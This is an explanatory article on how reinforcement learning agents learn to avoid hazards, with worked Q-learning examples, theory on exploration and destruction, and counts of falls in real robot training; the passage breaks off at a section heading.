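# Learning to avoid hazards in reinforcement learning: from experienced damage or from similarity

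## Trial and error, damage and similarity

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying things and receiving a numerical score for the results. Engineers have used it to build strong players of video games and Go, and to control robots. The agent usually learns that a situation is harmful by getting into it, often many times. In a video game it only loses points, but a physical machine can be destroyed. The agent could instead infer that a situation is dangerous because it resembles one already known to be dangerous, as people constantly do. How far this inference can replace experienced damage depends a good deal on what counts as similar.

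*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of research problems by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, describes a hypothetical robot that cleans offices. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

The robot's *state* is its situation as the learning algorithm receives it, such as its position, the camera image, and whether the mop is wet. In each state it picks an *action*, such as mopping the patch in front of it or moving on. The environment returns a new state and a *reward*, a single number that may be negative. The *policy* is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. A *value* is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from a state or an action, usually with later rewards counting for less. A *hazard* is a state, or an action in a state, that harms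 the agent or its surroundings. A *harmful visit* occurs each time the agent actually enters such a state or takes such an action.

### One update, with numbers

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, is among the simplest algorithms for learning values. In its basic form it keeps a table with one number, $Q(s,a)$, for every action $a$ in every state $s$. After each step the algorithm changes one entry:

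$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the agent's new state. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. The term with the maximum is the table's current value for the best action in the new state.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.9$, and every entry starts at 0. The robot faces a white wall socket and mops it. The reward is −100 and the episode ends, so there is no future value to add. The entry for "mop" at the white socket becomes 0 + 0.5 × (−100 − 0) = −50. A second accident lowers it to −75 and a third to −87.5.

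Down the hall is a brass floor socket that the robot has never mopped. Its entry for "mop" is still 0 after three short circuits at the white socket, because those updates changed a different cell of the table. Suppose ordinary movement uses a little battery, with a reward of −1 per move. Once the robot has moved past the brass socket, the entry for "move on" there is 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5 (taking the next state to be worth 0). Because 0 is larger, an agent that picks the action with the highest value will mop the brass socket and cause a fourth short circuit.

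The −50 also doesn't affect the values of earlier steps on the robot's path. Suppose "move on" has a value of −0.5 at the white socket too. When the robot approaches the socket, the update for that approach uses the best action available on arrival, which is "move on", so the approach gets 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × (−0.5)) = −0.725. Ignoring the −50 is reasonable if the robot always takes the action it rates best, but learning agents also explore. Under a common rule called epsilon-greedy, the agent takes a random action a small fraction of the time, and at the white socket that action may well be the wrong one.

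Less exploration would mean fewer accidents, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without enough exploration, the agent's value estimates for untried actions stay wrong. The proof that tabular Q-learning finds the best policy assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, along with some conditions on the step size. To meet this assumption, the office robot would have to keep shorting out sockets indefinitely.

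### When one visit changes other estimates

A table does not work for camera images because the robot will almost never see exactly the same image twice. The usual remedy is *function approximation*, which replaces the table with a formula that uses adjustable weights to compute the value from a description of the state. Changing a weight changes the value of every state whose description involves that weight.

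The simplest such formula is a weighted sum of two features, used here for the action "mop". The first feature is 1 if the thing in view has slots, and the second is 1 if it has a white plate. Both weights start at 0. The white socket has both features, so with a step size of 0.25, one accident there changes each weight by 0.25 × (−100) = −25. The effect of this single accident on four objects is as follows.

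| Object in front of the mop | Slots, white plate | Really dangerous? | Value of "mop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| White wall socket | 1, 1 | yes | −50 |
| Brass floor socket | 1, 0 | yes | −25 |
| Blank white cover plate | 0, 1 | no | −25 |
| Frayed lamp cable | 0, 0 | yes | 0 |

The robot now has a reason to avoid the brass socket, which it has never touched. This is *generalisation of danger*. It also avoids the blank plate, which is *over-generalisation*, and fails to avoid the cable, which is *under-generalisation*. The brass socket and the blank plate get the same number because each shares one feature with the known hazard, so the arithmetic does not distinguish the good inference from the bad one.

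A neural network is a much larger formula of the same kind, except that it also learns its own features. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, write out how an update for one state and action, $(s,a)$, changes the estimate for another, $(\bar s,\bar a)$. To a first approximation, with the step size put back in, the change is

$$\alpha \;\nabla_\theta Q(\bar s,\bar a)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a)\;\delta ,$$

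where $\delta$ is the error that the update corrects (the bracket in the Q-learning rule) and each $\nabla_\theta Q$ is a gradient, the list of numbers that records how sensitive an estimate is to each weight. If the two lists point the same way, the estimates move together. In the socket example the gradients are just the feature lists, and the formula gives 0.25 × 1 × (−100) = −25 for the brass socket, as in the table.

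A network always contains a kind of similarity measure, even if nobody designed one. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) argues that generalisation between states arises from the network's own structure, and that learning can become unstable when one state's update has too much influence on others. Tang and Berseth cite a finding by Schaul and colleagues (2022) that, in a widely used variant of Q-learning with a neural network, one ordinary update changed the preferred action in about 10% of the states in the agent's stored experience. But Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, found that training a network on its own later estimates, as Q-learning does, easily leads to too little generalisation. I think we can only say that the two results are compatible. A preferred action can flip when two values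 are nearly equal and one of them moves slightly, so frequent flips don't require broad generalisation.

A harmless experience can also weaken what the robot has learned about a hazard. If it wipes the blank plate and nothing happens, the correction raises the weight on "white plate", which also raises the value of mopping the white socket from −50 to −43.75. Researchers call it *forgetting* when later training erodes what a neural network learned earlier. The proof of convergence also no longer applies. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, attributes this problem to the deadly triad: function approximation, learning from one's own estimates, and learning about one policy while following another. Q-learning with a neural network combines all three.

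### How bad the harm is, and who finds out

The figure of −100 does not distinguish between recoverable harm, lasting damage and destruction. A robot that bumps into a chair leg loses a second and carries on. A bent wheel worsens the results of every later action, and if the state description leaves out the wheel's condition, the values learned with a straight wheel are now wrong. If the first accident destroys the robot, it can still yield a lesson in principle, but only if the record survives outside the robot and another robot can use it. Amodei and colleagues draw the same contrast between an Atari game, where the agent loses some score, and the real world, where a bad action may destroy the agent or trap it somewhere it can't get out of. In what follows, a *catastrophe* is a harm that later good behaviour cannot make up for.

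Destruction is a *terminal state*, which means that it ends the episode and the value of whatever follows is zero by definition. Unless the designer adds a penalty for destruction, the agent learns only from that zero. A robot that receives a reward of −1 for each of ten remaining moves expects a discounted total of about −6.5 at $\gamma = 0.9$, so immediate destruction without a penalty, which has a value of 0, looks better than continuing.

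An agent can get its first example of a hazard without being damaged itself. The example can come from a simulator, where no real robot breaks, though Amodei and colleagues expected that some real exploration would remain necessary because a simulator cannot capture every complex situation. It can also come from a report, such as another robot's log or a photograph labelled "dangerous", or from a mentor who watches and intervenes or answers the agent's questions. Expert demonstrations are slightly different because an expert who cleans an office well never mops a socket, so the recording contains many examples of safe behaviour but none of the hazard.

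*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) starts from the observation that humans and animals learn to avoid many permanently damaging states without ever experiencing them. It also describes how avoiding a remembered danger can go too far. Other vehicles are a potential danger to a self-driving car, but a car that avoids them all can't drive in traffic.

### What "similar" can mean

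Two states can look alike, as a hoverfly and a wasp do. They can have similar measured features, such as temperature; bathwater at 60 °C scalds about as badly as bathwater at 62 °C. They can be only a few steps apart, like the edge of the pavement and the traffic lane, even if they look nothing alike. Or they can belong to the same category, like bleach and drain cleaner, which both burn the skin although they differ in colour, smell and bottle.

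These relations often give different results, so the choice among them determines what the agent avoids. A hoverfly looks like a wasp but is harmless. A person at the edge of the pavement is safe as long as they stand still, so the number of steps to a hazard reflects the margin for error more than the harm.

Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021) express the choice mathematically in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*. A *metric* assigns a distance to every pair of states. At one extreme, every state is at distance 1 from every other, and nothing the agent learns about one state applies to another, as when it learns with a table. At the other extreme, every distance is 0, so the agent applies whatever it learns about one state to all of them, which makes it less accurate.

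For a metric in between to be of use, values must not change too abruptly with distance. One standard condition, Lipschitz continuity, requires a constant $K$ such that

$$|V(s) - V(s')| \le K\,d(s,s')$$

for all pairs of states. If a known hazard has value −100, $K$ is 10, and a new state lies at distance 2, then the new state's value can be no higher than −80, and the agent can know this without going there. At distance 15 the same inequality allows anything up to +50, which is no warning at all. The whole inference rests on the condition being true for the metric in question, and Le Lan and colleagues found that most of the commonly discussed metrics are poorly suited to algorithms that turn representations into values.

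One family of metrics compares states by what happens in them. Ferns (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, builds on a notion called bisimulation: roughly, two states are equivalent if every transition from one has a match from the other, and the matching transitions lead to states that are themselves equivalent. The version in Le Lan and colleagues turns this into a distance,

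$$d(x,y) = \max_a \big(\,|R_x^a - R_y^a| + \gamma\, W_d(P_x^a, P_y^a)\,\big),$$

where $R_x^a$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $x$, $P_x^a$ is the distribution of next states, and $W_d$ measures how far apart two such distributions are. For the office robot this gives just the right answer. The white and brass sockets are close, since mopping either has the same result, and the blank plate is far from both. The catch is that the formula needs the rewards and transitions as inputs. For a hazard that nobody has visited, those are the missing facts, and the agent has to fall back on appearance, measurements or categories to guess them.

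### Near a hazard, or far from anything safe

Inferring that a situation is near a known hazard is different from inferring that it is far from anything known to be safe, and either can be true without the other. For example, a busy road is a known hazard even to someone who crosses it every morning and finds it familiar. An empty corridor in a new building is unfamiliar but resembles nothing harmful.

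An agent that relies only on known hazards can miss those absent from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that must avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle. The car plans with a world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers (a *latent representation*) and predicts the next list. The training data contain no case of the car entering the purple rectangle, and when the model predicts the result of driving into it, the imagined car jumps to a safe place outside. A detector for known failures then misses the danger because the predicted state looks ordinary.

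Their remedy uses two separate tests. A classifier trained on labelled failures identifies known failures, and a state counts as a possible unseen failure if the model's uncertainty about the transition, $u$, exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. They estimate $u$ by training several predictors on the same data and measuring how much they disagree, after subtracting the part that comes from randomness in the world. The safety margin of a state is the smaller of the two results, so a state that fails either test counts as unsafe. A backup policy takes over before the car reaches a state from which it can no longer avoid failure.

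The errors of the second inference differ from those of the first and depend on its threshold. If the threshold is too low, familiar situations trigger alarms, and if it is too high, novel hazards go undetected. Seo and colleagues set it with a statistical procedure that limits false alarms by ensuring that familiar transitions pass with at least a chosen probability. The procedure does not set a similar limit on missed hazards, because nobody has labelled examples of situations that are by definition absent from the data. "Familiar" means familiar from all the training data, including failures, so the first test is still needed.

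### The problem as stated in 2016

The safe-exploration section of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argues for predicting danger rather than learning from damage, and later work still responds to its argument. It notes that common exploration rules have no mechanism for avoiding danger. Epsilon-greedy picks actions at random, and R-max treats unexplored actions optimistically. More sophisticated strategies, which follow one exploratory plan for a long time, could do more harm than random actions. Yet an agent should often be able to tell which actions are dangerous with little information about the environment. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs very little prior knowledge to see that buying a book about them is safer than buying a tiger.

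This argument appeals to intuition and depends heavily on what counts as "very little". A person who chooses the book already knows that tigers are large predators and books are not, whereas an agent with an empty table has neither category. Amodei and colleagues knew that engineers usually supply such knowledge by hand, for instance by programming a helicopter to climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. They thought this worked well when only a few things could go wrong and the designers knew all of them, but doubted that it would extend to an agent running a power grid.

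One of the routes they listed was bounded exploration, in which the agent explores freely inside a region known to be safe. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) applies this to the algorithm above. It gathers experience only with a policy that stays inside a predefined safe set, though in practice it tolerates a small probability of unsafe visits. It also changes the update so that learning doesn't depend on leaving the set. The agent again gets its knowledge of what is safe from outside, through a hand-written policy or a dataset. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) has a robot start in a small safe region and look for a goal. It scores the robot on safety violations, success and the number of states explored. The number of states explored matters because a robot could avoid all violations by never moving.

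Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments in a set of toy environments where the possible catastrophes follow enough of a pattern for a clever agent to predict them. They wanted the pitfalls to be conceptually distinct and to include both physical and abstract ones, because an agent trained on one idiosyncratic kind of catastrophe may learn to avoid only that kind.

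## What harmful visits cost an agent that can be damaged

Harmful visits are easy to count exactly in a toy environment like those Amodei and colleagues proposed. The environment below is made up for illustration, so its results come from arithmetic, not an experiment.

### Twenty pits

An agent must pass twenty pits. At each pit it can go straight ahead and fall in, or take a detour. It correctly values a detour at +1. It has no experience of pits and initially values each one at +2, but a fall returns −10. The learning rate (the step size α in the Q-learning rule) is 0.01, and the agent always takes the option with the higher estimated value.

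Designers often deliberately set initial values too high, because an agent that expects high rewards from untried options will try them. *Obstacle Avoidance through Reinforcement Learning*, an early study of a simulated vehicle by Prescott and Mayhew, set the initial value of every situation to the highest reward the vehicle could attain. After a collision, the vehicle received a negative reward and reversed briefly. Over 50,000 steps, the average distance between collisions grew from about 0.9 m to 47.4 m. The high initial values worked well there because collisions could not damage the vehicle.

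In the pit example, each fall closes 1% of the gap between the agent's estimate and −10. The gap starts at 12, so after $k$ visits the pit's value is

$$V_k = -10 + 12 \times 0.99^k .$$

After eight visits this is 1.07, which is still better than the detour, and after nine it is 0.96, which is worse. The agent therefore visits each pit nine times before it learns to avoid it, or 180 times for all twenty pits. If each visit destroys the agent with probability 0.05, it survives all 180 with probability $0.95^{180}$, or about 0.01%. On average, it is destroyed on its twentieth visit, which is its second visit to the third pit if it deals with the pits one at a time.

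These figures assume that a fall changes the value of one pit only. Generalisation of danger reduces them sharply:

| A fall changes the value of | Falls needed | Chance of surviving them |
|---|---|---|
| that pit only | 180 | 0.01% |
| that pit, and the others at half strength | 18 | 40% |
| all pits equally | 9 | 63% |

At half strength, each fall moves the other pits' values 0.5% of the way to −10. The agent still falls into the first pit 9 times. By then the second pit's value is down to 1.47, so the agent falls into it only 5 times, then into the third twice and the fourth and fifth once each. The other fifteen pits' values have dropped below +1 without a visit.

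Even when all pits share every update, the agent has a 37% chance of destruction, because it still needs nine falls to learn about pits. A higher learning rate would reduce the number of falls needed. With a learning rate above 1/12, a single fall lowers a pit's value below +1, so even an agent that doesn't generalise needs only twenty falls and has a 36% chance of surviving them. However, one unlucky result then changes the estimate a lot.

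*SafeExplorer* (2026), a study of simulated walking robots, uses a similar count called falls-to-success, the number of training falls before the average reward reaches a threshold and stays there. It averages this count over the successful runs and reports how many runs succeeded. The number of successful runs would matter even more for a robot that a fall could destroy, because destruction would remove many of the runs with the most falls and make the average over the surviving runs too low.

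### Why mistaken avoidance persists

Suppose there are also ten harmless tiles that look like pits, which the agent first meets after it has learned about the pits. Stepping on one is worth +2. If the agent shares updates equally among everything that looks like a pit, it values these tiles at 0.96 too, so it takes the detour and loses 1 per tile, or 10 on each pass. The agent that learned about each pit separately avoids this loss because its estimate for a new tile is still +2, which happens to be correct.

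If falls only lose points, the tiles could eventually make generalisation score worse than learning each pit separately. A fall is 11 points worse than a detour, so equal sharing gains 1,881 points by avoiding 171 falls, and the tiles cancel that gain after about 188 passes. But if each fall also carries a 5% risk of destruction, only about one in ten thousand of the agents that learn each pit separately survives to make those passes.

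The agent never discovers its mistake, because it updates only the values of the options it takes. The detour returns +1 every time, as expected, which tells the agent nothing about the tiles. Four steps on a tile would bring its value back above +1, but the agent never takes the first one. Researchers who study human decisions call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a stove again, even a cold one.

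*The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) illustrates the asymmetry with restaurants. People return to the places they like and avoid those where they ate badly, so they are less likely to correct an underestimate than an overestimate. The asymmetry doesn't require complete avoidance. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extends the theory to learners who only sample an option less when they think it is inferior.

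Bad luck can cause the same mistake even when similarity plays no part. Suppose a tile usually returns 2, but once in a hundred steps it trips the agent and returns −10. The tile's average value is still 1.88, but at a learning rate of 0.1, one early accident lowers the agent's estimate from 2 to 0.8, and the agent never steps there again.

*The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* offers a closer parallel to the tiles. It uses a model simulation and an experiment to trace a similar bias to people's habit of attending to only some features when they categorise things. An agent that judges by colour will likewise group the tiles with the pits. Depth would distinguish them, but the agent can't learn that depth matters while it avoids every dark patch.

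Random exploration would eventually correct the tiles' values, but the agent would probably not survive long enough. Suppose the agent now keeps a separate value for each pit and tile, and random steps take it onto each of them equally often. By the time it has stepped on the average tile four times, it has fallen into pits about 80 times, which it has about a 2% chance of surviving. If pits and tiles still share a single value, exploration does not solve the problem at all, because the four safe steps that make the tiles attractive also make the pits attractive.

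### Curiosity and destruction

An agent that never stopped exploring would eventually correct every mistaken avoidance. But Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that exploring this thoroughly in a dangerous environment leads to destruction or something close to it.

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes ergodicity, meaning that an agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption. Their agent has one lifetime and cannot restart. After each action it receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the environment can be any one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.

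Let $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the expected discounted future reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the best value that any policy could achieve from there. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment,

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

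This standard is modest in that it compares the agent with the best it could do from its present position. An agent stuck at the bottom of a pit meets the standard if nothing it could do there would help. But the standard is also ambitious, because it covers every computable environment.

The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment $\mu$, the *No Heaven Assumption*. The agent must have no way to secure near-maximal reward forever:

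$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) < 1 .$$

Maximal reward may still occur now and then, even infinitely often.

The last definition concerns what the agent can bring about. An event is *accessible infinitely often* if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed, computable plan for $k$ steps would cause the event with probability greater than some $\varepsilon > 0$. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible. The theorem is that, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent under the No Heaven Assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible.

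If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either gets destroyed or eventually stops having any recognisable chance to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, could not lose every means of self-destruction without also losing many of its other abilities.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent has fallen into a pit 99 times and then stays away forever. A second environment could match the real one exactly, except that the hundredth fall leads to maximal reward for all time. This environment is computable, so the agent has to become optimal in it too. But the agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it also stays away in the second, where its value remains below the 1 it could get by falling again. That contradicts the optimality requirement.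 The same argument applies to every later fall.

The agent must therefore try every computable plan infinitely often from every recognisable situation that keeps recurring, a result Cohen and colleagues call the "Try Everything" lemma. If each of $N$ separate attempts at a dangerous plan destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$, its chance of surviving them all is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. This is the same calculation as $0.95^{180}$ for the pits, except that $N$ grows without limit, so the chance of survival goes to zero.

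Some agents meet only a weaker standard, which requires the shortfall to vanish on average over time. For these agents, a second theorem gives the slightly weaker result that either destruction happens or the situations from which it is accessible stop taking up a lasting share of the agent's time. Cohen and colleagues also show that the negative results apply to three known designs that meet one standard or the other (Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq), even without the No Heaven Assumption.

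The theorem doesn't specify when the accident will happen, so it doesn't rule out a very long and useful life beforehand. "Inaccessible" is also a broad category, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that destruction, on some definitions, could become inaccessible for odd reasons that wouldn't count as real incapacitation. A fence around the pits would be a harmless way to make them inaccessible only if the agent couldn't get over it, and an agent that tries everything will try climbing it.

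The more important limit is the requirement to do well in *every* computable environment. However closely a new pit resembles twenty known ones, there is a computable environment in which it is the exception, so an agent that has to meet this requirement must check. Inference from similarity prevents harmful visits only if the agent leaves some questions unanswered, such as whether the dark patches ahead are tiles.

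AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, is not asymptotically optimal and may at some point stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate why with a simplified case. At each step, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 chooses between a safe reward of 1/2 and a gamble that gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the gamble always giving 0.

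Trying the gamble once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always playing safe, so some exploration is worthwhile. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it never pays rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent is right to stop. But if the gamble starts paying at step 200, the agent will never find out. One of the three researchers faced a similar problem as a child, when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough and was bothered that he could never safely find out. The researchers propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and in the long run does at least as well as the mentor.

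### What damage does to the lesson

Each harmful visit gives the agent a sample, but the damage also affects what the agent can learn from it. An agent that dies in a pit can't use what it learned there. Surviving is misleading evidence about the danger. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows that a Bayesian agent that survives a real risk of death becomes more confident that its environment is safe.

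Suppose the agent in the pit example considers two hypotheses equally likely: falls never destroy it, or each fall destroys it with probability 0.05. After it survives nine falls, the probability it assigns to the second hypothesis has dropped from 50% to 39%, and after 45 it is 9%. The agent has applied the rules of probability correctly, but only its own destruction would prove the second hypothesis, and it can't update after that.

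Passing the record on to another robot helps only if the reward reflects what happened. The same work defines the probability of death as the amount by which the probabilities of all possible next observations fall short of 1, which is the chance that no observation follows. It proves that this is equivalent to a death state with zero reward. Such agents therefore seek death if their rewards are negative and avoid it if their rewards are positive.

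In a variant of the pit example, each pit destroys the robot, the designer records a 0 instead of −10, and replacement robots inherit the value table. Each pit's value then falls from 2 towards 0, and 69 robots must be destroyed in a pit before its value drops below the detour's +1. If the detour were worth −1, no number of destroyed robots would be enough. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* adds a learned fear penalty in experiments where death likewise produces no signal of its own.

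Damage that the agent survives can also undo its avoidance. When the agent first prefers the detour, it values the detour at 1 and the pit at 0.96, although the pit's true value is −10. Suppose the falls have bent a wheel and detours are now worth 0. Once the agent has learned this, it prefers the pit again, and it must fall into each pit ten more times before it goes back to avoiding them.

Faults can also make a policy that worked well on an intact body ineffective. *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) introduced four kinds of fault into one of the two legs that mainly push a simulated four-legged robot forward, and the policy learned on the intact body was no longer effective. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (2016) treats recovery of a six-legged robot that has lost a leg as a new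 learning problem. The robot has to take its surroundings into account while it relearns, because a wrong decision may damage it further.

Even a harmless change of body can have this effect. In *SHOES* (2026), attaching flat shoes to a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, visibly slowed its walking. Fine-tuning on the robot with 30,000 steps of constrained exploration restored its backward speed without damaging the hardware. Even without shoes, the robot reached only about half the commanded speed of 0.30 m/s under the original policy.

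One experiment goes against this pattern. In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot* (2025), researchers buckled half of a soft robot's actuators, or broke them with a bolt cutter, midway through training on a balancing task. The robot learned almost as well as it did without the damage. It kept learning afterward, so it could adjust to its changed body, which a robot running a finished policy cannot do. The researchers also chose the damage, and it left the robot able to balance.

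### Falls, breakages and repairs on real robots

Real robots can learn from scratch without ruinous damage if their builders prepare for it. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot whose parts cost about $2,200, excluding the material for its 3D-printed body. The team ran two learning algorithms on it, with five trials of 80 minutes each, and it learned to walk in every trial. One leg broke during these experiments, and the team repaired it within 10 minutes and carried on. They also occasionally had to stop the robot by hand to free its legs from its cables.

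The robot broke only one leg in more than 13 hours of learning, but that count leaves out other damage and the work done to prevent it. During development, earlier versions had cracked leg housings, a fractured hip cover and worn foot tips, and Lupu and colleagues strengthened the parts in response. They chose oversized motors and a leg design that keeps the robot from hitting itself. For one algorithm, they also cut the initial random movement from 5,000 steps to 2,000, partly because random actions could damage the robot. The robot still gradually wore holes in its feet, and its walking ground fine dust from the wooden floor, which changed the friction.

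An older project, *ROBEL* (Ahn, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), reports a longer record of over 14,000 hours of training on low-cost robots, a three-fingered hand and a four-legged walker. The hand costs $3,500 and takes about 4 hours to assemble from off-the-shelf parts, and the walker costs $4,200 and takes about 6. *ROBEL* also counts how often a policy exceeds the limits on joint position, speed and motor current, which measures the strain on a robot before anything breaks. These robots, too, were cheap and modular by design, so their long service doesn't show what the same exploration would do to an industrial machine.

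Two-legged robots have further to fall. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) reports 38 falls in tests on concrete and unpaved roads. Two hardware failures occurred, from loose screws and glue, and the robot could usually be restarted within 3 to 5 seconds. The failure rate was about 5% per fall, the same as the risk in the pit example, but these failures were repairable, unlike the pit's. Larger robots have done worse. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) reports that robots fell in 26 of the 46 trials at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response competition, and that 25 of the falls required human help. Those robots were performing tasks, and learning by trial and error would normally involve more falls.

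Some teams try to prevent the falls during learning. In *SLowRL*, Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) freeze a policy trained in simulation and train only a small correction to it. If the robot tilts too far, a separate recovery policy takes over and returns it to a stable stance. They compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network, in a second simulator and on a real Go2 robot.

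Fine-tuning without safeguards averaged 14.25 falls or crashes per run for trotting and 69 for jumping. The recovery policy reduced these to 7.5 and 17.5 (27 for jumping in the paper's text), and the full method reduced them to 0 and 2. The starting policy was deliberately fragile, and the published counts do not separate simulated falls from real ones, so the counts are more useful for comparing the methods than for estimating how often a real Go2 would fall.

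Another approach is to catch the robot. Researchers usually hang a learning humanoid from a fixed frame, but Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trains Robot*, point out that the frame restricts its movements and drags it about, and that someone has to reset it after each failure. They replaced the frame with a robot arm that holds the humanoid by four elastic ropes and gradually reduces its support. When the torso tips too far or the sideways pull becomes too strong, the trial stops and the arm lifts the humanoid back into position. The humanoid doubled its walking speed after 20 minutes of training. It is 56 cm tall, weighs 3.4 kg and costs less than $6,000, but training it to walk safely required the arm, a force sensor and a programmable treadmill.

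## Agents that forget what harmed them

An agent that has learned to avoid a hazard can later forget to avoid it. As with the white socket and the blank plate, training on harmless states can push the hazard's value back up, sometimes until the agent enters it again. In *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016) studied this problem in the deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. They found that even in toy environments, a DQN may go through thousands of catastrophes before it learns to avoid them, and may later repeat the same mistakes.

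Lipton and colleagues define a catastrophe as any state that the best policy would never enter. In their games, this means a fall, a dropped pole or a lost life. The player can always start again, so "catastrophe" does not imply permanent harm here.

### Adventure Seeker

Lipton and colleagues designed a very simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show the problem. A player stands on a hill that slopes upward to the right. The state is a single number $s$ between 0 and 1, the player's position. Each turn the player moves left ($a = -1$) or right ($a = +1$), and the position changes to

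$$s_{t+1} = s_t + 0.01\,a_t + \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,0.01^2).$$

The term $\eta$ is a random nudge, typically about as large as the step. The reward for each turn is $s_t$, so the player earns more at higher positions. Each episode starts with the player between 0.25 and 0.75 and ends when the player goes above 1 or below 0. A fall has no separate penalty, so the player loses only the rewards it would have collected later.

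The solution is to move right when below some threshold and left when above it. A player that turns back at 0.9 has about ten steps of margin and will hardly ever fall. If it starts in the middle, it collects about 37 points in the first 50 turns. A player that always goes right collects about as many in that time, but then it falls off. Until then, it is almost impossible to tell from the rewards that one policy is far worse than the other.

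A DQN quickly learns a good policy for this game, but with further training it collapses into always moving right. Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the reward. At first the agent falls often, so its training data contain many falls and it learns to turn back. It then gathers new data under this safe policy, with almost no falls. As it trains on these data, little keeps its value estimates near the edge low. In the places the agent still visits, reward increases with height, and a network can easily extend that pattern to the edge.

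A DQN keeps past experiences in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, which slows forgetting. Suppose the agent falls 100 times in its first 10,000 turns and then stops falling. About a quarter of random batches of 32 experiences then contain a fall. After a million turns, only about one batch in 300 does, even if the buffer has kept everything. If the buffer keeps only the latest 100,000 turns, it no longer contains any falls.

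### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues' remedy is a second neural network, the fear model, which estimates how likely a state is to lead to a catastrophe within a few moves. The method needs a detector that recognises a catastrophe once it has happened. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. When the agent reaches a catastrophe, the algorithm adds the last $k_r$ states before it to a danger buffer and the episode's earlier states to a safe buffer. The number $k_r$ is the *fear radius*. If the episode was shorter than the radius, all of its states go into the danger buffer.
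2. After every turn, the algorithm trains the fear model on a small batch, half from the danger buffer with the label 1 and half from the safe buffer with the label 0. The model's output for a state, $F(s)$, lies between 0 and 1.
3. The algorithm also trains the DQN after every turn, but subtracts a penalty from the number that the DQN learns to predict. Written without the discount factor, as in the paper, the new target is

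$$y_t = r_t + \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a') - \lambda\,F(s_{t+1}).$$

The *fear factor* $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the episode ends, the target is $r_t - \lambda$. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ gradually from 0, because Lipton and colleagues found that training was more stable that way.

In Adventure Seeker, $\lambda$ is 40. If the fear model outputs just 0.1 for the ground ahead, stepping onto it lowers the reward by 4 points, whereas going right instead of left raises the next reward by only about 0.02. The reward therefore strongly favors turning back before the agent reaches the edge.

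The even split between the buffers counters the dilution described above, because dangerous states make up half of the fear model's training data however rarely the agent now meets them. Lipton and colleagues also tried the simpler remedy of showing the DQN its catastrophes more often. This did not improve on the ordinary DQN, and they concluded that the agent needs a danger zone around the catastrophe.

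The even split also makes the fear model overestimate danger. Suppose one kind of state makes up the same share of both buffers, but safe states outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1 in actual play. A well-trained fear model will give this kind of state a value of 0.5, although only 1% of visits to it lead to a catastrophe. The agent then avoids states that are nearly always harmless, which is a form of over-generalisation.

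### When the penalty leaves the best policy alone

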